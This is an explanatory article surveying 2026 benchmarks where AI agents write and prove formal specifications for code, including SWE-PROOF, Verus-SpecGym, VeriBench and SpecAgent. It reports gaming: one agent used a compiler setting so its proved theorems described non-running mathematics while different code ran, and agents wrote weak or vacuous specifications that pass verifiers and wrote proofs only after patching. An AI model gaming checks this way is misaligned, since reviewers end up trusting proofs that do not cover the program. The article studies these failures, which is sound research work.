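Three of the cases involve `munkres`, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference version uses the Hungarian algorithm, a fast method, and takes 409 lines of Lean. To prove that its answer is optimal, an agent must show how each bookkeeping step relates to the final cost. Three agents instead wrote a program that tries every possible assignment and keeps the one with the lowest cost. This makes the proof fairly easy, because the program does almost exactly what the specification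 describes. In the proof-only mode, every agent proved 12 of the 19 specifications but could not prove those about optimal cost.

The simpler program gives the right answer for every input, but 20 workers and 20 jobs have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible assignments, which would take 77 years to check at a billion a second. None of the specifications limits the running time, so the agents didn't break any rules. In the other two cases, agents used Lean's built-in sorting function instead of one they would have had to reason about from scratch, which seems a good choice.

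While developing the benchmark, Ye and colleagues found a more troubling solution to a shortest-path problem. The agent defined its function as "the cost of the shortest path, if there is one", which Lean accepts as mathematics but cannot run. The agent then used a compiler setting to make the program run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm instead. The theorems about shortest paths were true by definition, and none concerned the algorithm that ran. That algorithm agreed with the reference on all 20,440 test graphs, so testing did not reveal the problem. The benchmark now rejects any solution that uses this setting in the agent's implementation.

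Agents didn't always simplify their code to make the proofs easier, even though they were free to. In a repository of polynomial arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.8 left 16 draft files in which it tried to prove that its function agreed with a reference definition. It could have rewritten the function to match the definition, which would have made the proof immediate. Ye and colleagues found that agents generally settled on their code early and spent the rest of the time on proofs.

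### Errors in the given specifications

A low score on a fixed specification can also mean that the specification is wrong. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (2026) tested agents and other provers on VERINA and CLEVER, another Lean benchmark of small programs. The agents proved nearly everything in the correct parts of the benchmarks and repeatedly found errors in the rest. In several cases they proposed a fix and proved the corrected statement.

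*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, a later version of this work, reports that 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications are flawed, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every one of these findings. For the sound specifications, agents wrote a program and proved it correct in 67.9% to 92.3% of cases, depending on the model. The original CLEVER study had reported 14 successes out of 161 at this stage, under a ten-minute limit. Some of the earlier failures therefore came from the benchmark, since no prover can prove a false statement.

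While preparing their benchmark, Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference code violated it. They found 38 faulty specifications this way, in nine of the 43 repositories, and repaired them before the evaluation. Two specifications in one repository had passed human review even though one required a function to accept the character "=" as padding and the other required it to reject a range of characters that included "=".

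Agents found these errors because the errors blocked their proofs. A false statement has no proof, so an agent that keeps failing has a reason to look for a counterexample. But a weak specification makes the proof easier, so an agent can finish without noticing anything wrong. Agents did find reference specifications in CLEVER that allowed too much, but they had a second specification to compare with the reference. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't show that a specification is complete.

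### What people had already decided

These results show that current agents can prove nontrivial properties. Vero's repository on Huffman coding is the closest comparison with Zstd, which also uses Huffman coding. GPT-5.5, an earlier model than the one Luu used, wrote the functions at xhigh effort and proved all 127 specifications. The specifications came from a Coq project and don't describe Zstd's format, but they are far more demanding than a lemma about a valid cursor.

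At medium effort, GPT-5.5 proved only 14 of the 127, so a lack of proving ability might still explain some of Luu's medium-effort runs. It explains the xhigh runs poorly. If ability had been the main obstacle, the formal work should have improved a great deal at xhigh, but Luu's agents put only a little more work into Verus.

Some of the agents in his experiment might have failed at a harder proof if they had tried one. None of these studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best results in Verus come from Claude models. The Verus tasks also contain few loops, whereas a decoder has many. Experts had already structured the code in those tasks to make it verifiable, but an agent that has just written a decoder may have to reorganise it before verifying it.

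In all of these studies, the proving agent received the property from someone else, usually a person. Yang and colleagues write that they have no evidence that models are good at breaking down a project's overall goal into the right specification for each function. The agents in Vero invented useful helper lemmas, but they could judge each one by whether it helped prove the theorem they were working on. Luu's Verus agents had no such theorem. Their lemma about a valid cursor passed the verifier and satisfied the instruction to use Verus, and they got no sign that it was the wrong thing to prove.

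## How strong are the specifications that agents write?

A verifier accepts weak specifications as well as strong ones, so researchers need another way to score agents' specifications. They have tried running a specification on right and wrong answers, comparing it with an expert's, and checking whether it is strong enough to prove some further property.

The contract for max shows how these measures can disagree. Without its third clause, the contract accepts the wrong answer 6 for inputs 3 and 5, so a test with that answer would reveal the missing clause. A comparison with an expert's version would reveal it too, if that version included the clause. But if the rest of the program only needs the result to be at least as large as both inputs, the two-clause contract is strong enough by the third measure.

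### Specifications tested on right and wrong answers

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had agents write a Verus precondition and postcondition for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The agents didn't have to write the program or prove it correct. They had Verus, its documentation, a worked example and a detailed prompt by Verus experts, with a limit of 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

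Verus specifications are logical formulas, which normally can't run, so the researchers extended a Verus feature that compiles specifications into ordinary Rust. For example, "for every i below n" becomes a loop. For each test case, the scoring program first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts the case or that it rejects it. If Verus can prove neither, the program runs the compiled specification. A specification counts as correct only if it gives the right result on every test.

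| Test case | Right verdict | Average number per problem | Consequence of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | accept | 80 | The proof doesn't cover that input |
| Invalid input | reject | 21 | A correct program may be impossible to verify |
| Right output | accept | 78 | A correct program may fail to verify |
| Wrong output | reject | 55 | A wrong program may verify |

Most of the cases that a specification should reject come from "hacks", which are inputs that Codeforces contestants submit to break a rival's program after it has passed the official tests. An input that the site rules invalid becomes a test of the precondition. If the input is valid and the program gives a wrong answer, that answer becomes a test of the postcondition. So the specifications have to exclude mistakes that real programmers made.

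Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a correct specification for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. The paper dates from May 2026, so newer models may do better.

While they worked, agents could check their draft specifications against three sample cases. These contained only valid inputs or correct outputs, so a specification that accepted everything would have passed. On 76.6% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's specification accepted every valid input and correct output in the full set of tests. About a quarter of those specifications also accepted something they should have rejected, compared with about 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

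In one problem, the input is n rectangles, some n − 1 of which are guaranteed to share a point, and the program must find such a point. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex both wrote preconditions that check each rectangle's coordinates but leave out the guarantee, so they allow three rectangles that don't touch. That input has no right answer, so a correct program could not be verified. Anyone who attempted the proof would probably notice the omission.

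In another problem, the program must split a range of integers into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that required only that the two numbers in each pair not both be even. For the range 3 to 6, it accepts the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3. A faulty program could therefore pass verification.

GPT-5.3-Codex made a stranger omission in a problem about choosing four sticks to form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. It wrote a helper function that compares this value for two rectangles but never used it, so its postcondition accepts any rectangle that the sticks can form.

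Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a postcondition that rejected correct answers to a problem asking how many points with integer coordinates lie inside at least one of several circles. The postcondition calculated the number itself by cutting the circles into horizontal strips, sorting the strips and merging those that overlap. It rejected 13, the correct answer for a circle of radius 2 centred at 0 and one of radius 1 centred at 1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every test with a simpler description, which counts, at each horizontal position, the points inside the tallest circle there. Gemini's postcondition would block a correct program, and it could also accept a wrong program that made the same error in merging strips.

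These failures don't usually mean the model misunderstood the problem. Agarwal and colleagues could also test whether GPT-5.3-Codex could write the program for 187 of the problems it had specified wrongly, and it solved 153 of them (82%) in Python. A program only has to produce one acceptable answer for each input, but a specification also has to exclude every unacceptable one.

The problems that GPT-5.3-Codex solved also varied from run to run. It scored similarly in three runs over the whole benchmark (57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6%), but it wrote a correct specification at least once for 75.6% of the problems and all three times for only 34.8%. Writing several specifications for each problem and comparing them might therefore help, if someone could tell which was correct.

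### A language model as the judge

Asking a language model whether a specification matches the requirement is much cheaper than collecting tests or hiring an expert. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge the 527 of its own specifications that compiled. For each one, they gave it the problem statement, a few test cases and the specification.

| | Correct according to the tests | Wrong according to the tests |
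|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 310 | 49 |
| Judge rejects | 26 | 142 |

The judge agreed with the tests in 86% of cases, but it accepted 49 of the 191 wrong specifications (26%), even though a concrete test case showed each of them to be wrong. About one in seven of the specifications it accepted was faulty. The judge also rejected 26 specifications that passed the tests. Some of these rejections may be correct, because the tests are finite and could have missed a fault that the judge detected.

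This matters for studies that have no such tests. Several benchmarks, including the one by Deng and colleagues, use language models to assess specifications. If their judges make errors at a similar rate, the overall scores may still be roughly right, because here the judge accepted 68% of the specifications, compared with 64% for the tests. The judge's verdict on any single specification is much less reliable. An agent that reviews its own contract before starting a proof depends on that single verdict, and the faults the judge misses are likely to include subtle ones.

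The 26% figure comes from one model judging its own work, so it isn't a general error rate. A different model might find more errors, especially where the first model made the same mistake in both writing and judging. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this.

### Theorems compared with an expert's

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom by having them decide which theorems to state. Each agent received a Python file with a short description, a working function and tests, and had an hour to produce a Lean version with its own tests, theorems and proofs. The agents couldn't see the reference file that human reviewers had prepared for each task.

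The benchmark has 884 tasks, but the main results cover a smaller core of 176 reference files. These are mostly short exercises, classic algorithms, security examples and simplified functions from Python's standard library. The score combines three numbers between 0 and 1: whether Lean accepts the file as well formed, what share of the stated theorems the agent proved, and how closely the theorems match the reference. If we call these numbers C, P and M, the combined score is

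(C × P × M)^(1/3).

The score is *conjunctive*, meaning success on one part can't make up for complete failure on another. If an agent's theorems had nothing to do with the reference, M would be 0 and so would the score. With an ordinary average, the agent could still earn a third of the marks for a well-formed file.

| System | Well-formed files (C) | Theorems proved (P) | Match with reference (M) | Combined |
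|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 1.000 | 0.237 | 0.102 | 0.289 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.224 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one call without tools | 0.310 | 0.282 | 0.105 | 0.209 |
| Leanstral v2 | 0.292 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.103 |

A perfect score for well-formed files does not show that an agent proved its theorems, because Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof and the benchmark allowed agents to use it. VeriBench's launch page shows a file that compiles, passes a few tests and contains named theorems, although its main claims are unproved. Codex proved only about a quarter of the theorems it stated, and Claude Code about a ninth.

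The comparison between Claude Code and the single call to the same model is more informative. With tools and feedback from Lean, the share of well-formed files rose from 31% to 100%, but the match with the reference stayed at about 0.10. The comparison isn't exact, because only the single call was given a reference file from another task as an example. Still, the result makes sense, because Lean can detect a badly written theorem or a failed proof but can't detect that an important theorem is missing.

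The score of 0.10 measures how nearly equivalent the agents' theorems were to the reference, not the share of properties they covered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the two and rated their equivalence from 0 to 10, three times for each task. The task's score was the median rating divided by 10. An agent could therefore lose marks for stating a different set of useful theorems. For max, it might prove that max(a, b) equals max(b, a) and that max(a, a) equals a. Both are true and neither is vacuous, but together they don't establish that max returns the larger number. A theorem stronger than the reference would also fail to be equivalent to it, even though it would imply everything in the reference.

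In the earlier of the two available drafts, Miranda and colleagues called the number "coverage" and reported a correlation of 0.70 between a calibrated judge and human ratings. The later draft calls it "equivalence" and no longer relies on that calibration, because the files needed to repeat it are missing. It instead reports that a separate judge, built on GPT-5.3-Codex, correlated at 0.61 with the human ratings, and at only about 0.38 when the comparison used rankings. Nobody has calibrated the Sonnet judge that produced the published scores, and it may favour or penalise Claude Code, which runs the same model.

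On average, the references contain complete proofs for only about 57% of their theorems. An unproved theorem may be false, and about half of the reference specifications in CLEVER had faults. Miranda and colleagues also didn't ask human experts to do the tasks, so nobody knows how closely a second expert's theorems would match the reference. The benchmark gives good evidence that agents often state theorems quite different from those an expert chose, but weaker evidence about how much of the program's behaviour the agents' theorems leave unspecified.

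### Contracts that have to support a proof

Agents appear to do considerably better in *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of C code from real repositories. The SpecAgent system uses separate agents to plan, write, repair and criticise annotations in ACSL, the contract notation for C. It may change only the annotations, which the verifier Frama-C checks against the code.

The study first used 50 programs, averaging 456 lines, from 14 repositories. Each program had verified reference annotations. The study measured *precision*, the share of an agent's annotations that were correct, and *recall*, the share of reference annotations for which the agent had written one at least as strong. To check whether two annotations matched, it used Frama-C to try to prove that each implied the other, so these results don't depend on a language-model judge.

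With DeepSeek-V4, SpecAgent reached 96.8% precision and 89.0% recall. Codex, a general-purpose agent, reached 91.7% precision and 82.4% recall with the same model, and 96.1% precision and 82.4% recall with GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the combination that Luu used for Zstd, produced most of what the reference contained when its task was to annotate given code. It is therefore hard to argue that the model can write only trivial specifications.

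The high recall shows that the agents can summarise what a program does, but not that they can work out what it should do. They wrote their annotations from the code, so an accurate annotation would reproduce any bug in it. ACSL contracts also contain routine clauses, such as which variables a function may change, and these are probably easier to match than a theorem about the program's purpose.

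SpecAgent also includes a neat test for weak postconditions that needs neither examples nor a reference. It calls a function twice with the same arguments and asks the verifier to prove, from the contract alone, that the results are equal:

```
m = max(a, b)
n = max(a, b)
assert m == n
```

The full contract for max passes the test, because only one number is at least a, at least b and equal to one of them. The two-clause contract, which requires only that the result be at least a and at least b, fails because it allows both 5 and 6 when the inputs are 3 and 5. But a contract that mistakenly describes the smaller number would pass, because it also allows only one result. A correct contract for finding the position of a 7 in the list 7, 7 would fail if it allowed either position. The test checks only whether a contract determines a single result, so somebody still has to check that the result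 is the right one.

In a second experiment, the agents' annotations had to support proofs of 811 assertions that were already in the code. Two-thirds of these concerned run-time errors in three real programs: a parser for security certificates, an operating system for small devices and a scheduler. In C, such errors include reading past the end of an array and dividing by zero.

Properties of this kind are much easier to state than full correctness because they are the same for every program. Before each access to `a[i]`, a tool can insert the assertion that `i` is at least 0 and less than the length of `a`, without knowing what the program is for. Verus's overflow check on `octuple` was of this kind. A full specification of a Zstd decoder, by contrast, has to define the Zstd format.

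To prove that i is within bounds, the agent may still have to write a precondition for the function, a postcondition for whatever function calculated i, and an invariant for the loop that changes i. But the assertion gives the agent a definite goal, and the proof usually fails if an annotation is too weak.

| Code | Average length in lines | Assertions | SpecAgent | Preguss | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
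| X509-parser | 1,199 | 140 | 140 | 125 | 113 |
| Contiki | 544 | 163 | 137 | 103 | 105 |
| Atomthreads | 1,451 | 239 | 109 | 109 | 99 |
| SV-COMP programs | 28 | 269 | 218 | 88 | 206 |
| Total | | 811 | 604 | 425 | 523 |

Codex supported 523 of the 811 proofs, against 604 for SpecAgent. On the three real programs alone, Codex supported 317 of 542 proofs (58%), and Preguss, a system designed for run-time errors, supported 337. Codex came close to SpecAgent on the last group, which consists of small programs from SV-COMP, a competition for verification tools. The main difficulty in those programs is finding loop invariants. A general-purpose agent with a verifier therefore does useful work on run-time errors, although a system with a more structured procedure does better.

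However, proofs of this kind, like the bounds proofs for Zstd, would miss a bug such as the OR that should have been an addition.

### Trivial or incomplete?

Most of these specifications are better described as incomplete than as trivial. The postcondition that accepted the pair (3, 6) still required every number to lie in the range and every pair to be disjoint from the others. The one for the sticks required a rectangle that the available sticks could form. Each covered most of the requirement but omitted one condition. Some of the other specifications were instead too strict. VeriBench's results are harder to classify because a low equivalence rating could mean that the theorems were trivial, incomplete or simply different.

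If a specification omits the condition that a program violates, the proof gives no more protection against that bug than Luu's vacuous proofs did. But a reviewer can fix a nearly complete contract by adding a clause about common factors, whereas they would have to start again if given a lemma that repeats its assumptions.

The setting probably explains much of the contrast with Luu's experiment, in which the agents had to choose which behaviour to describe. In the other two studies, the task determined the behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues gave their agents a skeleton with places for the precondition and postcondition, and Ma and colleagues gave theirs a program to annotate.

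Real repositories have less of this structure than contest problems. A contest statement defines every valid input and correct output in about a page, and the whole program fits in one file. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that software spread over many files may expose further weaknesses.

Contracts in a larger program also depend on one another. If a function's postcondition is true but weak, the verifier may reject the contract of another function that calls it, and the error message will point to the caller. An agent that looks only there can keep rewriting the caller's contract without success, because the fault is in the contract of the function being called. SpecAgent lets its agents go back and strengthen earlier contracts, and one agent looks specifically for weak ones. Adding this agent raised recall from 82.1% to 89.0% with DeepSeek-V4 and from 76.2% to 82.8% with GPT-5. Even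 so, only about 60 to 64% of runs ended with annotations that had all passed the verifier.

Existing tests could supply some of the missing structure, since a property-based test already states what its author expects of the code. In *FVSpec*, Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) collected 11,039 such tests from Python repositories and automatically translated 2,772 (25%) into Lean problems. Developers had chosen these properties for code they were maintaining, so agents would not have to choose them, which was the hardest decision Luu left to his agents. However, the proofs would still be about a translation of the Python code.

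## Does writing and proving its own specification help an agent fix real bugs?

Even an incomplete specification might improve a program, because an agent that writes one has to decide exactly what the code should do. Luu's Zstd runs showed no clear benefit, but they were too few to rule out a modest one. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, September 2026) tested for a benefit on 500 real bugs in Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.0% of the bugs unaided and between 83.8% and 85.6% when it was given a verifier and told to write and prove a specification. It fixed between 94.0% and 96.2% when it was given a correct specification.

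The bugs come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from 12 open-source projects. Nearly half of the bugs are from Django. The agent receives a bug report, called an issue, and a copy of the repository from just before the fix. It submits a patch, and the issue counts as resolved if the patch passes tests the agent never saw. Most of the official fixes are small, with the median fix adding four lines and removing two.

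### How a bug fix becomes something to prove

One issue concerns matplotlib, a plotting library. When a user draws a histogram as a stepped outline, the axis doesn't stretch to fit all of it, because matplotlib calculates the plot's bounds from a simplified list of points. If the outline has points at heights 1, 5 and 2, and the simplification drops the point at 5, the plot ends at height 2 and cuts off the peak.

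The specification describes the smallest box that contains every point:

```
xmin ≤ x ≤ xmax  and  ymin ≤ y ≤ ymax    for every point (x, y)
some point has x = xmin, and some point has x = xmax
some point has y = ymin, and some point has y = ymax
```

This contract extends the one for max to a list and to all four sides. Without its last two lines, a box far too large for the plot would satisfy it.

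The corrected code exists in two versions, a Python patch for the repository and a short Lean program for the proof. The Lean program goes through the points and widens the box whenever one falls outside. It gets the points from `sampledVertices`, which stands for existing code that the fix calls but doesn't change. Modelling that code and everything it calls would be far too much work, so an axiom states that, with simplification turned off, the function returns exactly the original points in order. The proof uses this assumption to show that the box contains all of them. If the real function dropped a point, the proof would still succeed and the plot would still be wrong.

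Ma and colleagues tested the axioms by running the real functions on generated inputs, and found no violation in the final set. How many axioms a benchmark needs depends on the tool. Their Nagini versions of the 500 issues use 264, and the Lean versions only three, because Lean can usually define an existing function outright or prove the theorem for every function that could take its place. (Their count gives no Lean axioms for any matplotlib issue, so the published example may be a simplified one.)

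The researchers built a version of each issue in Nagini, Lean, and Velvet, a small language inside Lean that leaves most of the proof to a solver. Agents wrote the specifications, models and proofs with access to the official patch and the hidden tests. Other agents then tried to find flaws in the results, and the specifications also had to reject the old buggy code and most mutants of the patched code. To check that a model behaved like the patched Python function, the researchers ran both on large sets of generated inputs. For Velvet and Lean, they first had an agent translate the model into Python, and they call this translation the weakest link in the guarantee.

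### Its own specification, or a correct one

The table shows the share of the 500 issues that Opus 4.8 resolved, judged only by the hidden tests. The last column covers specifications written in structured English, with sentences such as "when an object is deleted, the system shall clear its key".

| What the agent had | Nagini | Velvet | Lean | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
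| A request to write its own specification | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 84.2% |
| A supplied specification | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 97.8% |

The first row is a single result, since an agent without a specification has no use for a particular tool.

Ma and colleagues repeated most of the Nagini settings four times. On average, the agent resolved 0.25 percentage points fewer issues when it wrote its own specification than when it worked unaided. The 95% interval, based on the spread between runs, is about −1.7 to +1.2 points, so a benefit of even two points on these issues is unlikely. Writing the specification also more than doubled the number of tokens the model had to read per issue, from 200,000 to 438,000.

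One of the published transcripts suggests why the verifier made so little difference. Django had a bug in which deleting an object with no dependencies left its old identifier in memory. The agent read the relevant function, saw that a shortcut returned before the line that clears the identifier, and added the missing line. Its patch was identical to the official one. The agent wrote a Nagini model only after making the patch, and Nagini accepted the model on the third attempt. The two rejections concerned how Nagini's contracts refer to a field and gave the agent no information about Django.

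Opus 4.8 usually worked in this order, although its instructions told it to write and verify the model first and then derive the patch from it. It had an accepted proof before its first edit to the repository in only 24% of the Nagini runs, and it mostly used the proof to certify a decision it had already made. Luu's agents also left formal work until late, but they had no instructions about the order.

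### The apparent gain when the agent knows where to look

In another setting, the agent was told which functions and files the official fix changes. With this hint alone, its pass rate in the main results was 88.2%. When it also had to write and verify its own specification, the rate was 92.0% with Nagini, 91.8% with Velvet and 89.6% with Lean. Verification seems to add 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points once the agent knows where to work.

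The paper's appendix contradicts this. It lists four runs with the hint alone, at 91.4%, 93.0%, 91.8% and 93.0%. It describes the first as the run in the main results, but the main results give 88.2%. Other Nagini figures also differ between the appendix and the main results, mostly by about a point. Compared with the four-run average of 92.3%, verification gives no gain with Nagini or Velvet and a small loss with Lean. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Four runs that agree within 1.6 points are better evidence than one outlying figure, so the reported gain is probably an error.

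A supplied specification also reveals where the fix belongs, so the same discrepancy affects estimates of its value. The main text compares the supplied specifications with the 88.2% figure and concludes that most of their benefit goes beyond showing the location. In the appendix, the Nagini specifications add 11.4 points in total, but only 4.1 points more than the hint alone. For the 71 issues whose fix touches more than one file, the agent resolved 86.3% with either the hint or the full specification. The specification's largest gain over the hint was 10.7 points, on issues with three to five failing tests.

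### What the agents' specifications left out

Ma and colleagues also had the agent write a specification and a model that satisfies it, without writing a patch. In every run with Nagini, at least 499 of the 500 models verified, so the agent had little trouble with the proofs. Three language-model judges then assessed each specification for five properties. The judges could run the verifier on their own programs and test axioms against the real code. A specification passed if a majority accepted all five properties.

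| Property | Requirement | Nagini failures | Velvet failures | Lean failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound axioms | Every assumption about existing code is true | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Admissible | The precondition excludes no input that the corrected code handles | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Sound | Correct code satisfies the contract | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Complete | Buggy code doesn't satisfy the contract | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
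| Faithful | The specification covers all the behaviour the issue requires | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |

A contract for `octuple` that requires x to be 0 is not admissible. A contract for `max` that requires the result to exceed both inputs is unsound, and a `max` contract without the third clause is incomplete. Even a perfect contract for `max` is unfaithful if the issue also asks for a change to `min`.

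Overall, 46.0% of the specifications passed with Nagini, 60.0% with Velvet and 61.4% with Lean, an average of about 56%. The most common failure by far was a lack of faithfulness. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the agents modelling too few functions, although the agents correctly described the ones they did model.

That is probably only part of the explanation. For 355 of the 500 issues, the reference specification describes a single function, so an agent that found it had no others to cover. Yet the agent's Nagini specifications passed for only 52.8% of these issues, compared with 41.7% of the others. Agents may sometimes have modelled the wrong function, but they also described the right one in too little detail.

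A second transcript shows this. A web form built with Django could crash if a user entered an enormous year. The code already handled invalid dates by returning the user's numbers joined with hyphens, and the agent extended this handling to cover the new error. Its specification had two outcomes, a valid date and a fallback, and the verifier accepted the agent's Nagini model on the first attempt. The official fix has a third outcome. When a number is too large, it returns "0-0-0", and the form then reports an invalid date. The agent's patch returned the enormous year instead and failed the hidden tests. In a separate run on the same issue, all three judges rejected the agent's specification as unfaithful for the same reason.

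This isn't entirely the agent's fault. In the part of the bug report printed in the paper, the reporter complains about the crash but doesn't say what the form should return. To be faithful to an issue, an agent sometimes has to match a decision that the maintainers made later.

The judges' verdicts also need some caution, because Ma and colleagues checked the method with a stronger language model rather than human experts. Pairs of judges agreed about faithfulness 89% of the time, but they could make the same mistakes. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own Verus specifications, it accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones. The results also varied between runs on the same issue. Over four Nagini runs, the agent wrote an acceptable specification at least once for 72.2% of the issues and every time for only 23.6%.

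### Does a poor specification lead to a poor patch?

The judges also assessed the specifications that agents wrote alongside their patches, without seeing the patches or test results. They rejected 92.3% of the specifications for unresolved issues and 50.5% of those for resolved ones. In the Nagini runs, 22.3% of attempts with a rejected specification failed to resolve the issue, compared with 2.1% of attempts with an accepted one.

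A good specification is therefore a useful sign that the patch is right, but writing a better specification wouldn't necessarily have produced a better patch. An agent that misreads an issue will put the same mistake in both, as it did with the enormous year. And since the agent usually edited the code first, the specification may just describe what the patch already did.

The difficulty of an issue could produce the same pattern, since a vague report about several files is hard to specify and hard to fix. Ma and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains everything, partly because the judges rejected more than half of the specifications from successful Nagini attempts. Those rejections show that the judges were assessing something other than success, but hard issues could still make both bad specifications and failed fixes more likely.

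The comparison between settings is better evidence about cause, because the researchers decided which agents had to write a specification. It shows no benefit from writing specifications of the quality Opus 4.8 usually produced. To test whether quality matters, the researchers would have to vary it without also changing what the agent knows about the task, as supplying a correct specification does.

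### Information or formality?

The people and agents who wrote the supplied specifications knew the correct fixes. A screen removed text that gave the fixes away, but a specification can still reveal what the tests expect without showing any code.

An issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, is an extreme case. A function returned a list of thresholds for a classifier, and the first could exceed 1, which makes no sense for a probability. The reporter suggested capping the thresholds at 1. The maintainers instead set the first threshold to infinity, and the hidden tests require this, so an agent that follows the report fails. The supplied specification has to mention infinity, because otherwise it would accept a patch that the tests reject. It therefore gives the agent information that nobody could have learned from the report.

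Ma and colleagues recorded such exceptions for 17 of the Nagini specifications, 37 of the Velvet ones and 11 of the Lean ones, so they treat the results with supplied specifications as an upper bound. The exceptions can't account for the whole gain. With Nagini, the 11.4-point gain is 57 more issues resolved, and 40 would remain even if all 17 exceptions had turned a failure into a success. But specifications with no recorded exception also specify details that the issue report leaves open.

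The English specifications are the best evidence that information was what helped. They contain no formal language and the agent had no verifier to check its work against them, yet it resolved 97.8% of the issues, slightly more than with any formal version. They also tended to be broader, averaging about 15 criteria each, and often listed existing behaviour that the patch must preserve. Some may have revealed more than they should. The researchers recorded no exceptions for them, though a faithful English version of the scikit-learn specification could hardly avoid mentioning infinity.

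The way agents used Nagini supports the same conclusion. In the median run with a supplied specification, the agent called the verifier once and the verifier accepted the model, so the agent had no error messages to learn from. Some runs involved many rounds of correction, and the verifier may have helped in those. The experiment did not test agents that had a formal specification but no verifier, which would separate the effect of the specification from that of the verifier.

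### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Making the specification formal might still matter for bugs that the tests miss. To estimate the number of such bugs, Ma and colleagues had a language model search for inputs on which an accepted patch behaves wrongly. They counted a finding only if the agent's patch failed on the input and the official patch passed, and they discarded findings about behaviour that the task doesn't require.

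This search lowered the unaided agent's score from 85.0% to 58.2%. The paper describes the difference as 26.8% of the patches that passed the tests, but it is 26.8 percentage points of all 500 issues. Only 425 patches had passed, and the search overturned 134 of them, or about 32%. (One passage in the appendix says that this part of the experiment has not been run, although the main results include it.)

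The paper concludes that formal specifications close this gap and English ones don't. The figures behind that conclusion come from two different checks:

| Specification | Passed the tests | Also passed the further check | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 58.2% | Search for counterexamples |
| English, written by the agent | 84.2% | 57.2% | Search for counterexamples |
| English, supplied | 97.8% | 80.0% | Search for counterexamples |
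| Formal, written by the agent | 84.8% | 84.7% | Proof, and judges who compare model and patch |
| Formal, supplied | 95.1% | 94.2% | Proof, and judges who compare model and patch |

The formal rows are averages over the three tools. Their scores barely fall, but the appendix acknowledges that nobody searched for counterexamples to those patches after a verifier had accepted the models. The fourth row gives a reason to distrust the comparison, because agents' scores barely fell there even though the judges rejected about half of the specifications that came with successful patches. An agent can easily satisfy an incomplete specification that it wrote itself, so passing this check is weak evidence that the patch is free of bugs.

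A supplied specification is a much stronger standard, so the last row may reflect a real improvement, but the size of that improvement is unknown without the same search for counterexamples. The English specifications did help under this stricter test. The search overturned about 18% of the passing patches when the agent had an English specification, compared with 32% when it had none.

The proofs are also about the agent's model, written in Nagini, Velvet or Lean, and not about the Python patch that runs. Three language-model judges decided whether the model matched the patch, and they rejected 24 of 4,987 submissions (0.5%). Agents may well translate such small fixes accurately. But the researchers tested their own reference models against the repository on many inputs and describe no such test for the agents' submissions, so readers have to trust the judges that the model matches the patch.

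### Flaws in the benchmark

Other researchers had already found that SWE-bench's tests miss bugs. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that changed along with the official fix, which may not cover everything a new patch affects. In an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, a wrong patch passes the tests even though it fails to raise an exception that the official fix raises.

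The tests can also be too strict. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that tests written for one specific issue sometimes reject correct solutions. A patch that capped the scikit-learn thresholds, as the reporter asked, would fail for this reason. Some of the gain from a supplied specification may therefore come from the agent learning which of several reasonable fixes the tests accept, which would raise the score without improving the software.

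A search for counterexamples has the same problem if it treats the official patch as the only right answer. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests designed to reject plausible but wrong patches. It tries to avoid this problem by keeping the new tests independent of details specific to the official patch. Ma and colleagues discarded irrelevant findings for a similar purpose, but deciding what a vague report requires still takes judgment.

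All 500 issues and their fixes are public, so Opus 4.8's training data may include some of the fixes. That would raise the model's unaided score and leave less room for any method to improve on it.

### Larger repairs

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, where the official fixes change nine functions and 146 lines on average. They could not build a formal version of every task. In 16 of the 266, for instance, the fix only moved or renamed code, so the old and new versions compute the same values and a contract about values can't tell them apart. On the 242 tasks that worked in every format, the results were quite different:

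| What the agent had | Formal (range over three tools) | English |
|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| The functions and files to change | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| A request to write its own specification | 49.2–50.8% | 50.8% |
| A supplied specification | 55.8–59.9% | 73.1% |

Each figure comes from one run, so differences of a few points mean little. A loss of more than ten points in all four formats is harder to attribute to chance. The loss was as large for English as for Nagini, so the difficulty of formal languages can't be the main reason. Having to write a specification as well as a patch may have left the agent less able to complete a long repair, or the agent may have patched only the part it had specified.

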